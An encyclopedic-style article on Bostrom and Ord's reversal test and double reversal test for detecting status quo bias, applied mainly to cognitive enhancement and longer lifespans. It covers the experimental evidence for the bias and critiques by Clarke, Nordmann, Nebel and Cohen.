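# The Reversal Test: Bostrom and Ord's Check for Status Quo Bias

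## What is the reversal test, and why should it shift the burden of proof?

The reversal test is a method in applied ethics for checking whether an objection to some change rests on reasons or on a bias towards the way things already are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article in the journal *Ethics*. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity, such as average intelligence or the length of human life, should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If that would be bad too, they owe an explanation of why the present level is better than nearby levels. The article's main example is cognitive enhancement, the raising of human mental abilities. It also adds a two-stage version, the double reversal test, to address replies that the basic test does not answer.

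Bostrom and Ord start from a general difficulty in judging long-term consequences. Even if there were a safe, affordable way of making people cleverer, and doctors understood its immediate biological effects well, nobody could say what it would do to society over a century. Someone who knew all the results might still be unable to say whether they were good on balance. People face the same problems of prediction and evaluation when they marry or back a large social reform. Calculation can't settle such questions, so they rely on intuitive judgement. Some intuitive judgements are better than others, and finding and removing a strong bias will sometimes improve them more than collecting further facts would.

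Each side in a dispute over a new technology can accuse the other of bias, either for disliking whatever is new or for being infatuated with it. Bostrom and Ord wanted a procedure that would move the dispute beyond these accusations.

### Status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The word "inappropriate" matters because people often have good reasons for leaving things alone. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, leaves the word out because he argues that the bias can be rational. He also offers a way to detect it. If you would stop preferring an option on learning that it was never the status quo, you have good evidence that the bias was behind your preference.

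Much of the experimental evidence for status quo bias goes back to the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), they gave a questionnaire of decision problems to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one problem, the student inherits from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. Some students read a neutral version, in which the inheritance was a sum of money. Others read that a large part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. If people picked what they liked best, the existing investment should have made no difference.

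| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another was already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Bostrom and Ord report that an option became "much more popular" once it was the status quo, which slightly overstates the result for this version of the question. In all four rows the option was more popular as the status quo, but the groups were small and only the difference for municipal bonds was statistically significant. The evidence looks stronger across the whole questionnaire, where 31 of 54 comparisons were significant at a lenient 10% level. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option chosen by 25% of people in a neutral choice among four would be chosen by 38.5%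 if it were the status quo.

Another of their questions is more relevant to the reversal test. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and could choose from a range of amounts. Different groups read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. Their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. The amount students judged best shifted towards the previous commissioner's amount. This doesn't conclusively prove bias, because the previous commissioner's decision may be some evidence of what works.

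The second study that Bostrom and Ord rely on looked at people's actual electricity service. Researchers asked California customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. In the group with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's service, although it was cheaper. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The two groups are unlikely to differ that much in taste by chance. But the service was not assigned at random, and people who live with power cuts may have learned to cope with them.

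In a better-known experiment, one group of students received a decorated mug and another a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and everyone could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although by chance roughly half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord treat this as weaker evidence because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and keeping a mug you have grown fond of is not a mistake. Someone judging whether a social change would be good, however, is trying to reach the right answer, and can be wrong about how attached people are to present arrangements.

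Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, seems to explain part of the bias. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Nearly every change brings some gains and some losses, so a person who overweights the losses will tend to favour the status quo.

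Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four questions from the 1988 study in two experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. They found the bias in three of the questions, which were about splitting a road-safety budget, choosing investments, and choosing between college jobs. All four investment options showed the expected pattern but, as in 1988, the differences for the two kinds of shares were not significant. The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues also judged the 1988 study too small to give precise estimates, and they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive.

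Changing the car's colour takes one word to the dealer and carries almost no risk, whereas a new job or budget may have drawbacks left out of the question. If their guess about the car is right, some of the apparent bias in the other three questions is ordinary prudence, but the data could not settle this. Bostrom and Ord do point to further experiments that ruled out many rival explanations, including the cost of switching and the effort of thinking. They claim only that the evidence gives grounds for suspecting the bias in ethics as well, and they need the reversal test to find it in a particular argument.

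### The test and the reasoning behind it

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that raising a parameter, meaning any quantity that can go up or down, would make things worse overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would make things better or worse. If they say better, their view is consistent, they have a proposal of their own, and the test ends. If they say worse, they are treating the present value as a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. They then bear the burden of proof and have to explain why changing the parameter cannot improve matters. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

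In Bostrom and Ord's main example, the reverse question is whether it would be good to lower people's intelligence by some safe method. Hardly anyone thinks so, which leaves critics of enhancement to explain why the present level is about right. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations critics might give, based on evolution, transition costs, risk and the ethics of creating new people. The test covers only consequentialist reasons, which concern how good an act's results are. Someone who objects that altering embryos violates a right can keep that objection even if they can't explain why the present level is about right.

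A curve showing how good the results would be at each value a parameter could take has few peaks, unless it is very jagged. Nearly every point lies on a slope, where a small step one way would improve things. It would therefore be a coincidence to find the present value on a peak unless something has pushed it towards one, which is why the burden of proof falls on those who defend that value.

Suppose the range is divided into 100 steps and the curve is smooth, with three peaks. A step picked at random then has a 3% chance of being a peak. If the goodness of each step is instead random and independent of its neighbours, the chance rises to one in three, because a step and its two neighbours are equally likely to be the highest of the three. Landing on a peak would then hardly be a coincidence. The argument therefore works only where nearby values have similar results. That seems a fair assumption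 for average intelligence or life span, but less fair for the share of votes needed to pass a law, where moving from just over half to just under half would let two contradictory laws pass at the same time.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. In the earlier example with three peaks, if the peaks are evenly spaced and symmetrical, a jump of ten steps in either direction ends lower than it began from any starting point fewer than five steps from a peak. That makes nine starting points for each peak, or 27 in 100. So a person who objects both to doubling the human life span and to halving it may well be right, even if the present life span is not optimal. They would still have to address smaller changes, such as an extra five years.

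The defender's judgement is itself some evidence that the present value is a peak, so rarity alone does not settle the matter. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people make the judgement wrongly. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that people judge "worse both ways" 90% of the time when the present value is a peak and 30% of the time when it is not. If 1,000 parameters each have a 3% chance of being at a peak, about 30 are, and people correctly say so of 27. They say the same of 291 of the other 970. The judgement is therefore right in 27 of 318 cases, or about 8%. If the chance were 50% instead, the same judgement would be right 75% of the time, with equally reliable judges.

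The difference between 8% and 75% comes entirely from the starting chance. A defender of the status quo can try to raise that chance by naming something that keeps the parameter near its best value. Bostrom and Ord accept that such cases exist. For example, natural selection has plausibly tuned the ratio of heart size to body size, so the burden shifts back to anyone who thinks the average heart is too small.

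Status quo bias affects the 30% error rate. If it pushed that rate up to 60%, the 8% would fall to about 4%. If people were careful enough to make the mistake only 3% of the time, the 8% would rise to 48%, and the burden of proof would hardly shift. Shifting the burden therefore takes both the counting argument and the evidence of bias.

Someone who wrongly rejects both an increase and a decrease is mistaken about at least one of them, but the test alone doesn't show which. For intelligence, most people conclude that the mistake is about the increase, because they are so sure that lowering intelligence would be bad. When people are less sure that a decrease would be bad, a defender of the present value could just as well drop the objection to the decrease.

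### Longer lives and the control of parents over children

Bostrom and Ord found the reverse question in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report on using medicine for more than healing by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president. After listing many worries about slowing ageing, the council asked whether, if too long a life might lose some of its worth, people had already gone too far and should undo part of the past century's gains. In the next paragraph it said it would not favour this "even if it were doable". It denied that the present average was ideal, noted that the maximum life span had barely changed while American life expectancy rose by thirty years, and then dropped the question.

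That remark is a partial answer, because the thirty years came mostly from preventing early deaths, and someone can welcome that without wanting the maximum lifespan to rise. But as Bostrom and Ord point out, the reverse question applies to the maximum as well. Would it be good if the oldest people died ten years sooner? Anyone who says no, and who also thinks ten more years would be bad, has to justify the present maximum. They might argue that it gives people time to know their grandchildren and still leaves the young room to take over, but they would then need to show that either a shorter or a longer maximum would make this balance worse.

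Michael Sandel, a political philosopher and member of the President's Council on Bioethics, had asked for such an argument at a council session in March 2003, three years before the article appeared. He was discussing a staff paper that listed eight possible effects of longer lives, among them weaker commitments, fewer children and slower innovation. He granted all eight for the sake of argument and asked why an average lifespan of 78 years should be just right for all of them. If the nearness of death spurs people to achieve things, the average of 48 years a century earlier should have spurred them more. If people now feel too much pressure to achieve, a longer life might be a relief. He suspected that the paper gave "undue moral weight to the given".

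Charles Krauthammer, another member, had a similar impression and suggested that the council describe how longer lives might change society without judging whether the change was good or bad. This would avoid the test, which applies only to people who judge that a change would be bad overall. In print, the council mostly took this approach and wrote of "some possible problems". Bostrom and Ord therefore say only that if the council believes longer and shorter maximum lifespans would both be worse, it owes a convincing argument.

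Sandel himself opposes genetic enhancement, so his own question also applies to his view. In *The Case against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) argues that parents who design their children lose an "openness to the unbidden", the theologian William F. May's phrase for the readiness to accept a child one did not choose. Here Bostrom and Ord take the parameter to be the influence parents have over what their children are like. Parents already have a good deal of influence through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, embryo screening, diet and upbringing. A critic of enhancement who thinks more influence would be bad, but doesn't think less would be good, must explain why today's amount is the right one.

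Sandel seems to think that the best amount of parental control is lower than the present one. He complains that ambitious parents now go too far in demanding accomplishments from their children, and he wants people to "rein in the impulse to control". He still wants parents to shape their children to some extent, since he thinks they have a duty to help them excel and sees nothing wrong with curing disease. Bostrom and Ord allow that this position, which is consistent, may pass the test, though it could still be mistaken. Much of his position is also an objection to the pride of parents who want mastery over birth, whatever the results, and the test does not apply to that objection.

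Failing the test is evidence of status quo bias, but not proof. Nebel calls the test a good but fallible guide and notes that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias. An experienced nurse may fail it because they can't explain why a ward runs best with its present number of beds, and still be right that it does. A biased advocate may pass it by having a respectable reason ready for any number of beds. Bostrom and Ord mostly write of "reason to suspect" bias, but at one point they infer that if people's considered judgements change after the test, status quo bias had in fact affected the earlier ones. That inference is too strong, because people may also change their minds when the reverse question makes them notice for the first time how much they would lose if the parameter went down.

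## Does the test show that opposition to cognitive enhancement is biased?

Bostrom and Ord collected objections to cognitive enhancement from about a decade of writing on genetics and bioethics. Some critics expected cleverer people to get bored more quickly, compete harder or suffer from "existential dread". Others feared that they would invent more destructive weapons, or that only some people would get the enhancement and then oppress the rest. Still others saw little benefit to set against these harms. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Kean Birch argued that if all parents chose clever children, no child would end up ahead of the others, so nobody would gain.

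The reverse question, whether it would be good to lower intelligence safely, is a good reply to the claim that raising everyone's intelligence would benefit nobody. If only a person's rank mattered, lowering everyone's intelligence by the same amount would also change nothing, and a pollutant that did this to a whole country would be harmless. Few people believe that, because patients need clever doctors however those doctors rank. Rank does matter for things like university places, but that only reduces the overall gain and doesn't eliminate it.

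The reversal test is harder to apply to the worry about weapons. If average intelligence fell, people would invent fewer new weapons, but the old ones would still exist and the people in charge of them would be less able to handle them safely. A critic could therefore expect harm from either a rise or a fall in intelligence without being biased. Bostrom and Ord would answer that smarter people would also be better at dealing with dangers such as pandemics. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but the critic has still given a reason for preferring the current level of intelligence.

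The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu later developed a version of this worry. According to Justice Everywhere's *Just do(pe) it* (2025), they proposed halting research into cognitive enhancement unless moral enhancement advanced with it, because a "morally corrupt" minority could misuse the gains catastrophically. They object to cognitive enhancement coming before moral enhancement, and they can do so without thinking that present intelligence is ideal, so the test hardly applies to them. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese take up the philosopher John Harris's objection that the proposal would delay life-saving progress, and argue that it would also threaten the development of moral enhancement.

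### Enhancement for the wealthy

Bostrom and Ord consider the case where only the wealthy could afford the enhancement. They ask whether the world would improve if the wealthy instead suffered slight brain damage. Anyone who says no but still thinks the enhancement would be bad overall has to explain why the wealthy are now about as clever as they should be. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites had access to education.

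Some people may oppose lowering intelligence only because injuring anyone horrifies them, which has more to do with rights than with results. But most would probably still consider the loss bad if it came from an accident that nobody caused.

A critic could answer that the harm from inequality may not grow evenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the wealthy a step cleverer adds 3 units of benefit to society through their work but 5 units of harm, because they get far enough ahead to control politics. Making them a step less clever removes 3 units of benefit and only 1 unit of harm. Either change then leaves society 2 units worse off. The critic would still have to show that there is a threshold beyond which the harm rises sharply, and that society is close to it.

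Bostrom and Ord admit that the test has a limitation where equality is concerned. If a person of average welfare becomes either better or worse off, society becomes less equal, so that person's welfare is already at a local optimum for equality. They add that allowing the enhancement and offering it cheaply through public health care might be better than either a ban or a free market.

### Four defences of the present level

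Bostrom and Ord then set out the four best arguments they could find, on the critics' behalf, for keeping intelligence as it is.

The first is that if more intelligence were better, humans would already have evolved it. Bostrom and Ord give four reasons to doubt this:

- The environment has changed, and reading, arithmetic and long concentration matter far more than they did on the savannah.
- The trade-offs have changed too. A bigger brain needs more food and a bigger head makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans.
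- Natural selection may never have found some useful traits, especially those that need several mutations at once and are harmful when only half developed.
- Selection favours whatever spreads genes, which can include cheating and cruelty, and not what makes lives go well.

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, in *Normal Human Variation* (2013), extend the last point. Evolution, diet and social pressure shape people's traits independently of anyone's values, so the present levels are unlikely to be the best by those values. Their main example is serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Harris, who usually defends enhancement, had objected to using an antidepressant that raises serotonin to influence moral decisions, because in an experiment the drug made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. He considered this a change for the worse. Kahane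 and Savulescu reply that this would be a reason to lower serotonin, since everyone already has some.

They also point out that people differ, so there is no single present level to defend. If an IQ of 100 were ideal, about half the population would need their IQ raised and the other half would need theirs lowered, and hardly anyone wants to lower people's IQ. Even if the mixture of levels is what matters, as a defender could say, it would be surprising if the same blind processes that produced it had got it exactly right.

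This is a good argument against believing that the present level is ideal. It's a weaker argument for changing that level, because someone can know that a level is probably wrong without knowing how to improve it safely. Bostrom later took up this problem with Sandberg. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg 2008) advises anyone who proposes an enhancement to ask why humans have not already evolved that way. A reassuring answer would be that conditions have changed, that evolution could not have produced the trait, or that the trait is good for people but not for their reproductive success.

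The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, extra brain growth would have been hard to fuel. Now people might have enough food to support it, so Bostrom and Sandberg see no special evolutionary reason to distrust a method that produced it. They are more cautious about stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because scientists don't understand sleep's functions well.

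Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated this advice in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). They mention that mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. They also illustrate how slowly a useful trait can spread. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

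If nobody can explain why a trait has not evolved, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution unless there is other good evidence, such as long experience with the method. If the most likely explanation is that the trait does harm, they would leave nature's design alone. This advice puts a burden on whoever proposes a change, whereas the reversal test puts one on whoever opposes it. The two are compatible, because Bostrom and Ord assumed in 2006 that the method is safe, and the later advice helps to judge whether a real method would be. But critics who doubt that assumption can find some support in Bostrom's later work.

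The second defence is that enhancement would bring transition costs. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, whose reluctance to adopt the metric system may be reasonable even if metric units are better. Cleverer children might need new school curricula and harder games, and might clash with less clever parents. Bostrom and Ord reply that these problems would occur only once, while the benefits would last. They add that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that clever children already grow up with less clever parents.

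Bostrom and Ord also accept a defence of the status quo for height, because making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. The benefits of greater intelligence look much larger. Still, nobody can add up all the drawbacks, and status quo bias may affect how people weigh them against the benefits. This is one reason Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test.

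The third defence is risk. Someone may accept that the present level of intelligence could be better and still oppose raising it, because they think the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that the results may also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, a much earlier relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, poetry or music. Greater intelligence might also help people avert dangers they do not yet understand, so even someone who cares only about reducing risk has a reason to want it.

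The philosopher Steve Clarke, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), doubts that the tribe's decision would be so easy. Its members would probably live longer after the change, but he sees no good reason to think they would be happier, because people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. The example also relies on hindsight, since Bostrom and Ord chose a single case knowing how it turned out.

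The fourth defence is person-affecting ethics, the view that people should benefit those who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create a cleverer child instead of a different, less clever one. Bostrom and Ord reply that people who hold this view would still think it a bad idea to select embryos with disorders that cause severe mental disability. If they think so because of the effects on people already alive, the same reason may favour cleverer children, who could cure more diseases and look after the old better. The comparison is imperfect because a severe disability brings costs of care that ordinary intelligence doesn't.

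The reply is stronger for people who already exist. Everyone agrees it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint, so anyone who thinks a small increase would also be bad needs to explain why. A very large increase might turn someone into a different person, but children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

### Attempts that backfire

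Clarke's main criticism is that people can only attempt a change, and an attempt can fail and cause harm. Someone whose old watch loses a minute a day may refuse to open it to speed it up or slow it down because they would probably break it, even though they don't think losing a minute a day is ideal. In the same way, a critic can oppose attempts both to raise and to lower intelligence without thinking that the present level is best.

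Suppose, with invented numbers, that any attempt to raise or lower intelligence is equally likely to produce a gain of 10 or a loss of 20. The expected value of an attempt is half of 10 minus half of 20, or −5. Leaving intelligence alone has a value of 0, so it is the best choice even though a better level of intelligence exists.

Not knowing which direction is better would not usually make the expected value as low as −5. On a smooth curve, a small step in the wrong direction loses about as much as a small step in the right direction gains, so a blind guess has an expected value near zero. The expected value could be −5 only if the step were large or the attempt could also do some other damage.

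Clarke therefore rewords the test to ask about attempts to change a parameter in each direction, rather than successful changes. In this version, someone who thinks both attempts would be bad must explain why trying is unlikely to improve matters. They can do this by showing that attempts are likely to backfire, without having to show that the present value is a local optimum.

Bostrom and Ord had already accepted part of this, since they allow, in discussing risk, that someone can prefer the present level without thinking it is the best. But they assumed a medically safe method, which left out the most obvious way an attempt could backfire. Clarke knows of no critic of enhancement who had clearly separated the harm of a failed attempt from the side effects of a successful one.

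Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose. With the numbers above, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is more than two in three. Someone who feels the chance is 80% will expect a gain of 4, while someone who feels it is 50% will expect a loss of 5. If neither has any data, both will finish the test with the view they started with. Clarke argues that this happens wherever people's estimates of risk rest on clashing intuitions.

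Starting with a small trial may help them make progress. If researchers could stop a failing trial after a loss of 2, even the person who puts the chance of success at 50% should expect a gain of 4. Such a trial might be possible with a drug that wears off within a day, but not with embryo editing, because the children would have to live with the results.

### Nordmann's objections

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises ethicists who treat a technology that might be possible as though it were on its way. He includes Bostrom and Ord among these ethicists, and accuses them of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. The accusation is not quite fair, because Bostrom and Ord allow that someone could reject enhancement for its risks or transition costs without believing that human nature is at its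 best.

Nordmann also objects that Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to provide evidence that the threat is real, he says, but Bostrom and Ord want those who refuse to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compares them to creationists who want equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists are trying to avoid answering the overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no similar body of evidence for opposing enhancement. It is also reasonable to ask people who predict harm from both an increase and a decrease why they expect it.

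Nordmann's other objection is that people are not sets of parameters to be improved one at a time. The mice with better memories, for example, also felt more pain. Bostrom and Ord can partly accommodate this objection, because they ask about the overall results of a change, including its effects on other traits. But the more closely traits depend on one another, the more likely an attempt to improve one is to backfire. Nordmann also believes that people can make ethical judgements only from within their own historical situation, and comparing consequences does not answer that objection.

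He adds that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on remote possibilities. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replies in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that avoiding speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Kahane and Savulescu agree that the debate has dwelt too much on superhuman abilities. They prefer to discuss changes within the normal human range, such as giving most people an IQ of 140, and they consider such changes more feasible and still important.

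### How implausible are the critics' objections?

Bostrom and Ord conclude that the consequentialist objections are "extremely implausible" once people remove status quo bias. This is roughly right for a modest enhancement that is safe, works as intended and reaches everyone. Critics who predict more boredom, or no overall gain, have not explained why today's level of intelligence is better than a slightly higher one, and most of them would be dismayed if it fell.

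It is too strong to call opposition biased when it rests on concerns about weapons or unequal access. A critic with these concerns can give a reason to expect harm from both raising and lowering intelligence, and whether that reason is good enough depends on facts about society that nobody yet knows. The charge of bias also doesn't carry over to objections to real methods of enhancement. For example, someone may oppose editing embryos for intelligence because the edits may cause damage that doctors fail to notice, and the test does not answer that objection.

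Even a weak objection may have a cause other than status quo bias. A critic may distrust the companies that would sell the enhancement, or may be thinking of the history of eugenics. Nebel's way of detecting the bias would be more direct here. If people had always been slightly cleverer than they are now, would the critics want to make them less clever, so that they would be less bored and build fewer weapons? If not, their objection would be much harder to explain without status quo bias.

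## What does the double reversal test add, and can a preference for the status quo survive it?

A critic of enhancement can answer the basic reversal test in several ways, including the four defences of the present level. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to deal with all four at once. It is a story in two stages, with a question at each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that average intelligence in a society is 100 when a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. The poison would lower the average by 10, but scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by 10, so taking it would keep the average at 100. Nearly everyone would say that people should take it.

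Many years later, scientists discover that the poison is about to vanish. People's brains will gradually recover, the therapy will keep working, and the average will rise to 110 unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to try to stay at 100, perhaps by pouring more poison into the water or by having brain surgery.

| Situation | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
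|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison, no therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poison and therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| Therapy, after the poison fades | 0 | +10 | 110 |
| Therapy in a society that never had the poison | 0 | +10 | 110 |

The last two rows are identical, and the argument depends on this. Bostrom and Ord infer that if it is good to let people rise to 110 after the poison fades, it would also be good to give the therapy to people who never drank the poison. They call this a strong prima facie case, meaning that it holds unless someone finds a relevant difference between the two situations.

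The conclusion depends mostly on the second answer. The first answer shows only that 100 is better than 90, but it explains how everyone got the therapy without anyone choosing to raise intelligence above its old level.

"Status quo" can mean either the present value of a parameter or whatever will happen if nobody acts. These are usually the same, because leaving people alone keeps them at 100. They differ when the poison is about to fade, since it then takes an intervention to keep people at 100. A critic who opposed enhancement because they favoured the present value should want that intervention. If the critic doesn't, Bostrom and Ord take this as a sign that status quo bias had affected the critic's view of enhancement.

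Bostrom and Ord also say that the second answer already takes the four defences into account. If any of them gave people a good reason to keep the average at 100, it would also be a reason to hold it there when the poison faded. Someone who has thought about them and still wants the average to rise must believe the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they don't have to add up the drawbacks one by one.

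Bostrom and Ord give a similar example about ageing. If something in the environment threatened to shorten healthy life, a treatment that slowed ageing could make up for it. If the threat then passed, people would live longer than before, and hardly anyone would take up heavy smoking to prevent that.

The double test can also favour the status quo. Suppose people take growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then disappears. They may have good reason to stop taking the hormone, since continuing would make people taller, which would be inconvenient and bring no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is not realistic. Average height has risen with better nutrition, and they think it extremely implausible that the inconvenience of being taller could justify the medical risks of stopping the rise.

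### Are the two routes to 110 equivalent?

Bostrom and Ord consider two differences between the poisoned society and the healthy one. After years of therapy, people in the poisoned society would be used to the idea, so the rise to 110 might trouble them less, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this effect would be large enough to matter. Giving the therapy to healthy people might also set a precedent for more enhancement. They reply that anyone who objects on this ground has to show that further enhancement would be bad, and that it is much more likely to follow in this case than after an emergency.

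Bostrom and Ord then repeat the story. One poison after another enters the water, people take a new therapy each time, and the average goes up whenever a poison fades. With steps of 10, it rises from 100 to 200 after ten rounds. It is hard to name a round at which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison, but that is weak evidence that 200 is better than 100. Nobody can say at which inch people would become too tall, yet a population twelve feet tall would clearly have problems. Asking for the round is more useful against someone who accepts one rise and fears only that others will follow, since they need some idea of where the harm would begin.

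A more serious difference is that, by the time the poison fades, people have already made the sacrifices the therapy requires. Suppose ten points of intelligence are worth 10 units to society, the therapy requires giving up 7, and adjusting to a cleverer population requires giving up 5. During the poisoning, people give up 7 for the therapy to prevent a loss of 10, so they should take it. When the poison fades, they give up 5 to adjust and gain 10, so they should allow the rise. But a society that never had the poison would have to give up 12, for the therapy and the adjustment together, to gain the same 10.

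Both answers match what Bostrom and Ord expect, yet the healthy society should not use the therapy. The poisoned society bore the therapy's burden once and benefited twice. With these numbers, the inference works only if that burden is less than 5. Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is safe and affordable, so their example may well meet this condition, but many real methods might not.

The philosopher Christian Weidemann made a related objection in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009). He thinks the double test is sometimes useful but can confuse matters, because the main question about a real enhancement may be how its transition costs compare with its benefits.

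Risk raises the same problem. People facing certain brain damage can reasonably accept a therapy with unknown side effects, and many years later they will know what most of those effects are. Healthy people would be taking the same risk with no emergency and without that knowledge. Clarke's worry about attempts that backfire survives the double test, because by the time of the second question the attempt has already succeeded.

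### Is it only the poisoning that people object to?

People may refuse to put poison back in the water because they think it is wrong to poison anyone. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ in this way, since one involves acting and the other only allowing something to happen, but their argument concerns only consequences. A reader who finds the second question absurd can't easily tell how much of that reaction is about consequences.

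Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful result of doing nothing to a less harmful result of acting. Bostrom and Ord mention in a note that it may explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. A person with omission bias could refuse both to raise people from 100 and to bring them back from 110, whichever level was better. The double reversal test would then reveal an inconsistency without showing which answer was the mistake.

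Changing the story helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the poison will stay in the water, keeping the average at 100, unless engineers flush the pipes. Raising the average now takes an action, but most people would surely still want the engineers to do it, so omission bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may, however, see this more as curing an injury than as raising intelligence.

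If the therapy were a daily pill, people could stay at 100 by giving it up when the poison fades, and nobody would have to poison or operate on anyone. A critic of enhancement could recommend this without seeming absurd, just as a doctor stops a medicine when the illness has gone. In their height example, Bostrom and Ord do describe a treatment that people can stop. Their intelligence example is persuasive partly because the therapy is permanent, which leaves only unpleasant ways of staying at 100.

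The critic would still have to explain why people should give up a safe pill that makes them cleverer. Saying that the poison has gone doesn't show what is wrong with 110. The pill version removes the horror of poisoning but leaves the critic with much the same question as the basic test.

### Can it be reasonable to favour what exists?

A critic might answer that we should be biased towards keeping what is valuable, even if its replacement would be more valuable. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this view in *Rescuing conservatism*.

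Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's David. Suppose the statue were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. If only the amount of beauty mattered, he should do it. On Cohen's view, doing so would treat the David as a mere container for beauty. Cohen also thinks people can value a thing because of its relation to them, as a bride may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one. Third, he thinks people should accept some things as given.

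Cohen himself applied this to enhancement. He imagined a man gradually replacing his flesh with perfect artificial parts, and called the scene "ghastly". He also said he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, partly because they help make human beings the creatures people cherish. He did not say how much weight this reason should have when it conflicts with others. Harry (2007) partly disagreed with this reservation in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post on an early version of Cohen's argument.

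Nebel uses Cohen's view to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family. Nebel thinks something similar can be true of cultures, institutions and works of art.

This reason to preserve what already exists gives a critic of enhancement an answer to the basic test. Raising intelligence and lowering it might both damage something valuable, such as people's ways of life or their culture's understanding of itself. The critic doesn't have to claim that 100 is the best average IQ. If the average had always been 110, there would be the same reason to keep it at 110. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh the loss. He also warns that people may give the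 reason too much weight or use it as an excuse, especially where the status quo includes injustice.

Not everything about the present deserves this protection. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right with no transition costs. He says many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current rule. An average intelligence of 100 seems more like a traffic rule than the David, since people don't cherish averages. The critic therefore has to name the valuable things that a rise would destroy. It is plausible that a sudden, enormous rise would destroy such things, but much less plausible that a small one would.

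Cohen knew Bostrom and Ord's article but thought it did not apply to his view, because they limit their argument to consequences. Nebel replies that a principle about how to act can also affect how good the consequences are. He imagines someone who could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from their own mother, who would then drown. Leaving her the lifebuoy means one more death, but Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better overall because they acted rightly. In the same way, a world may be better because people preserved the valuable things in it.

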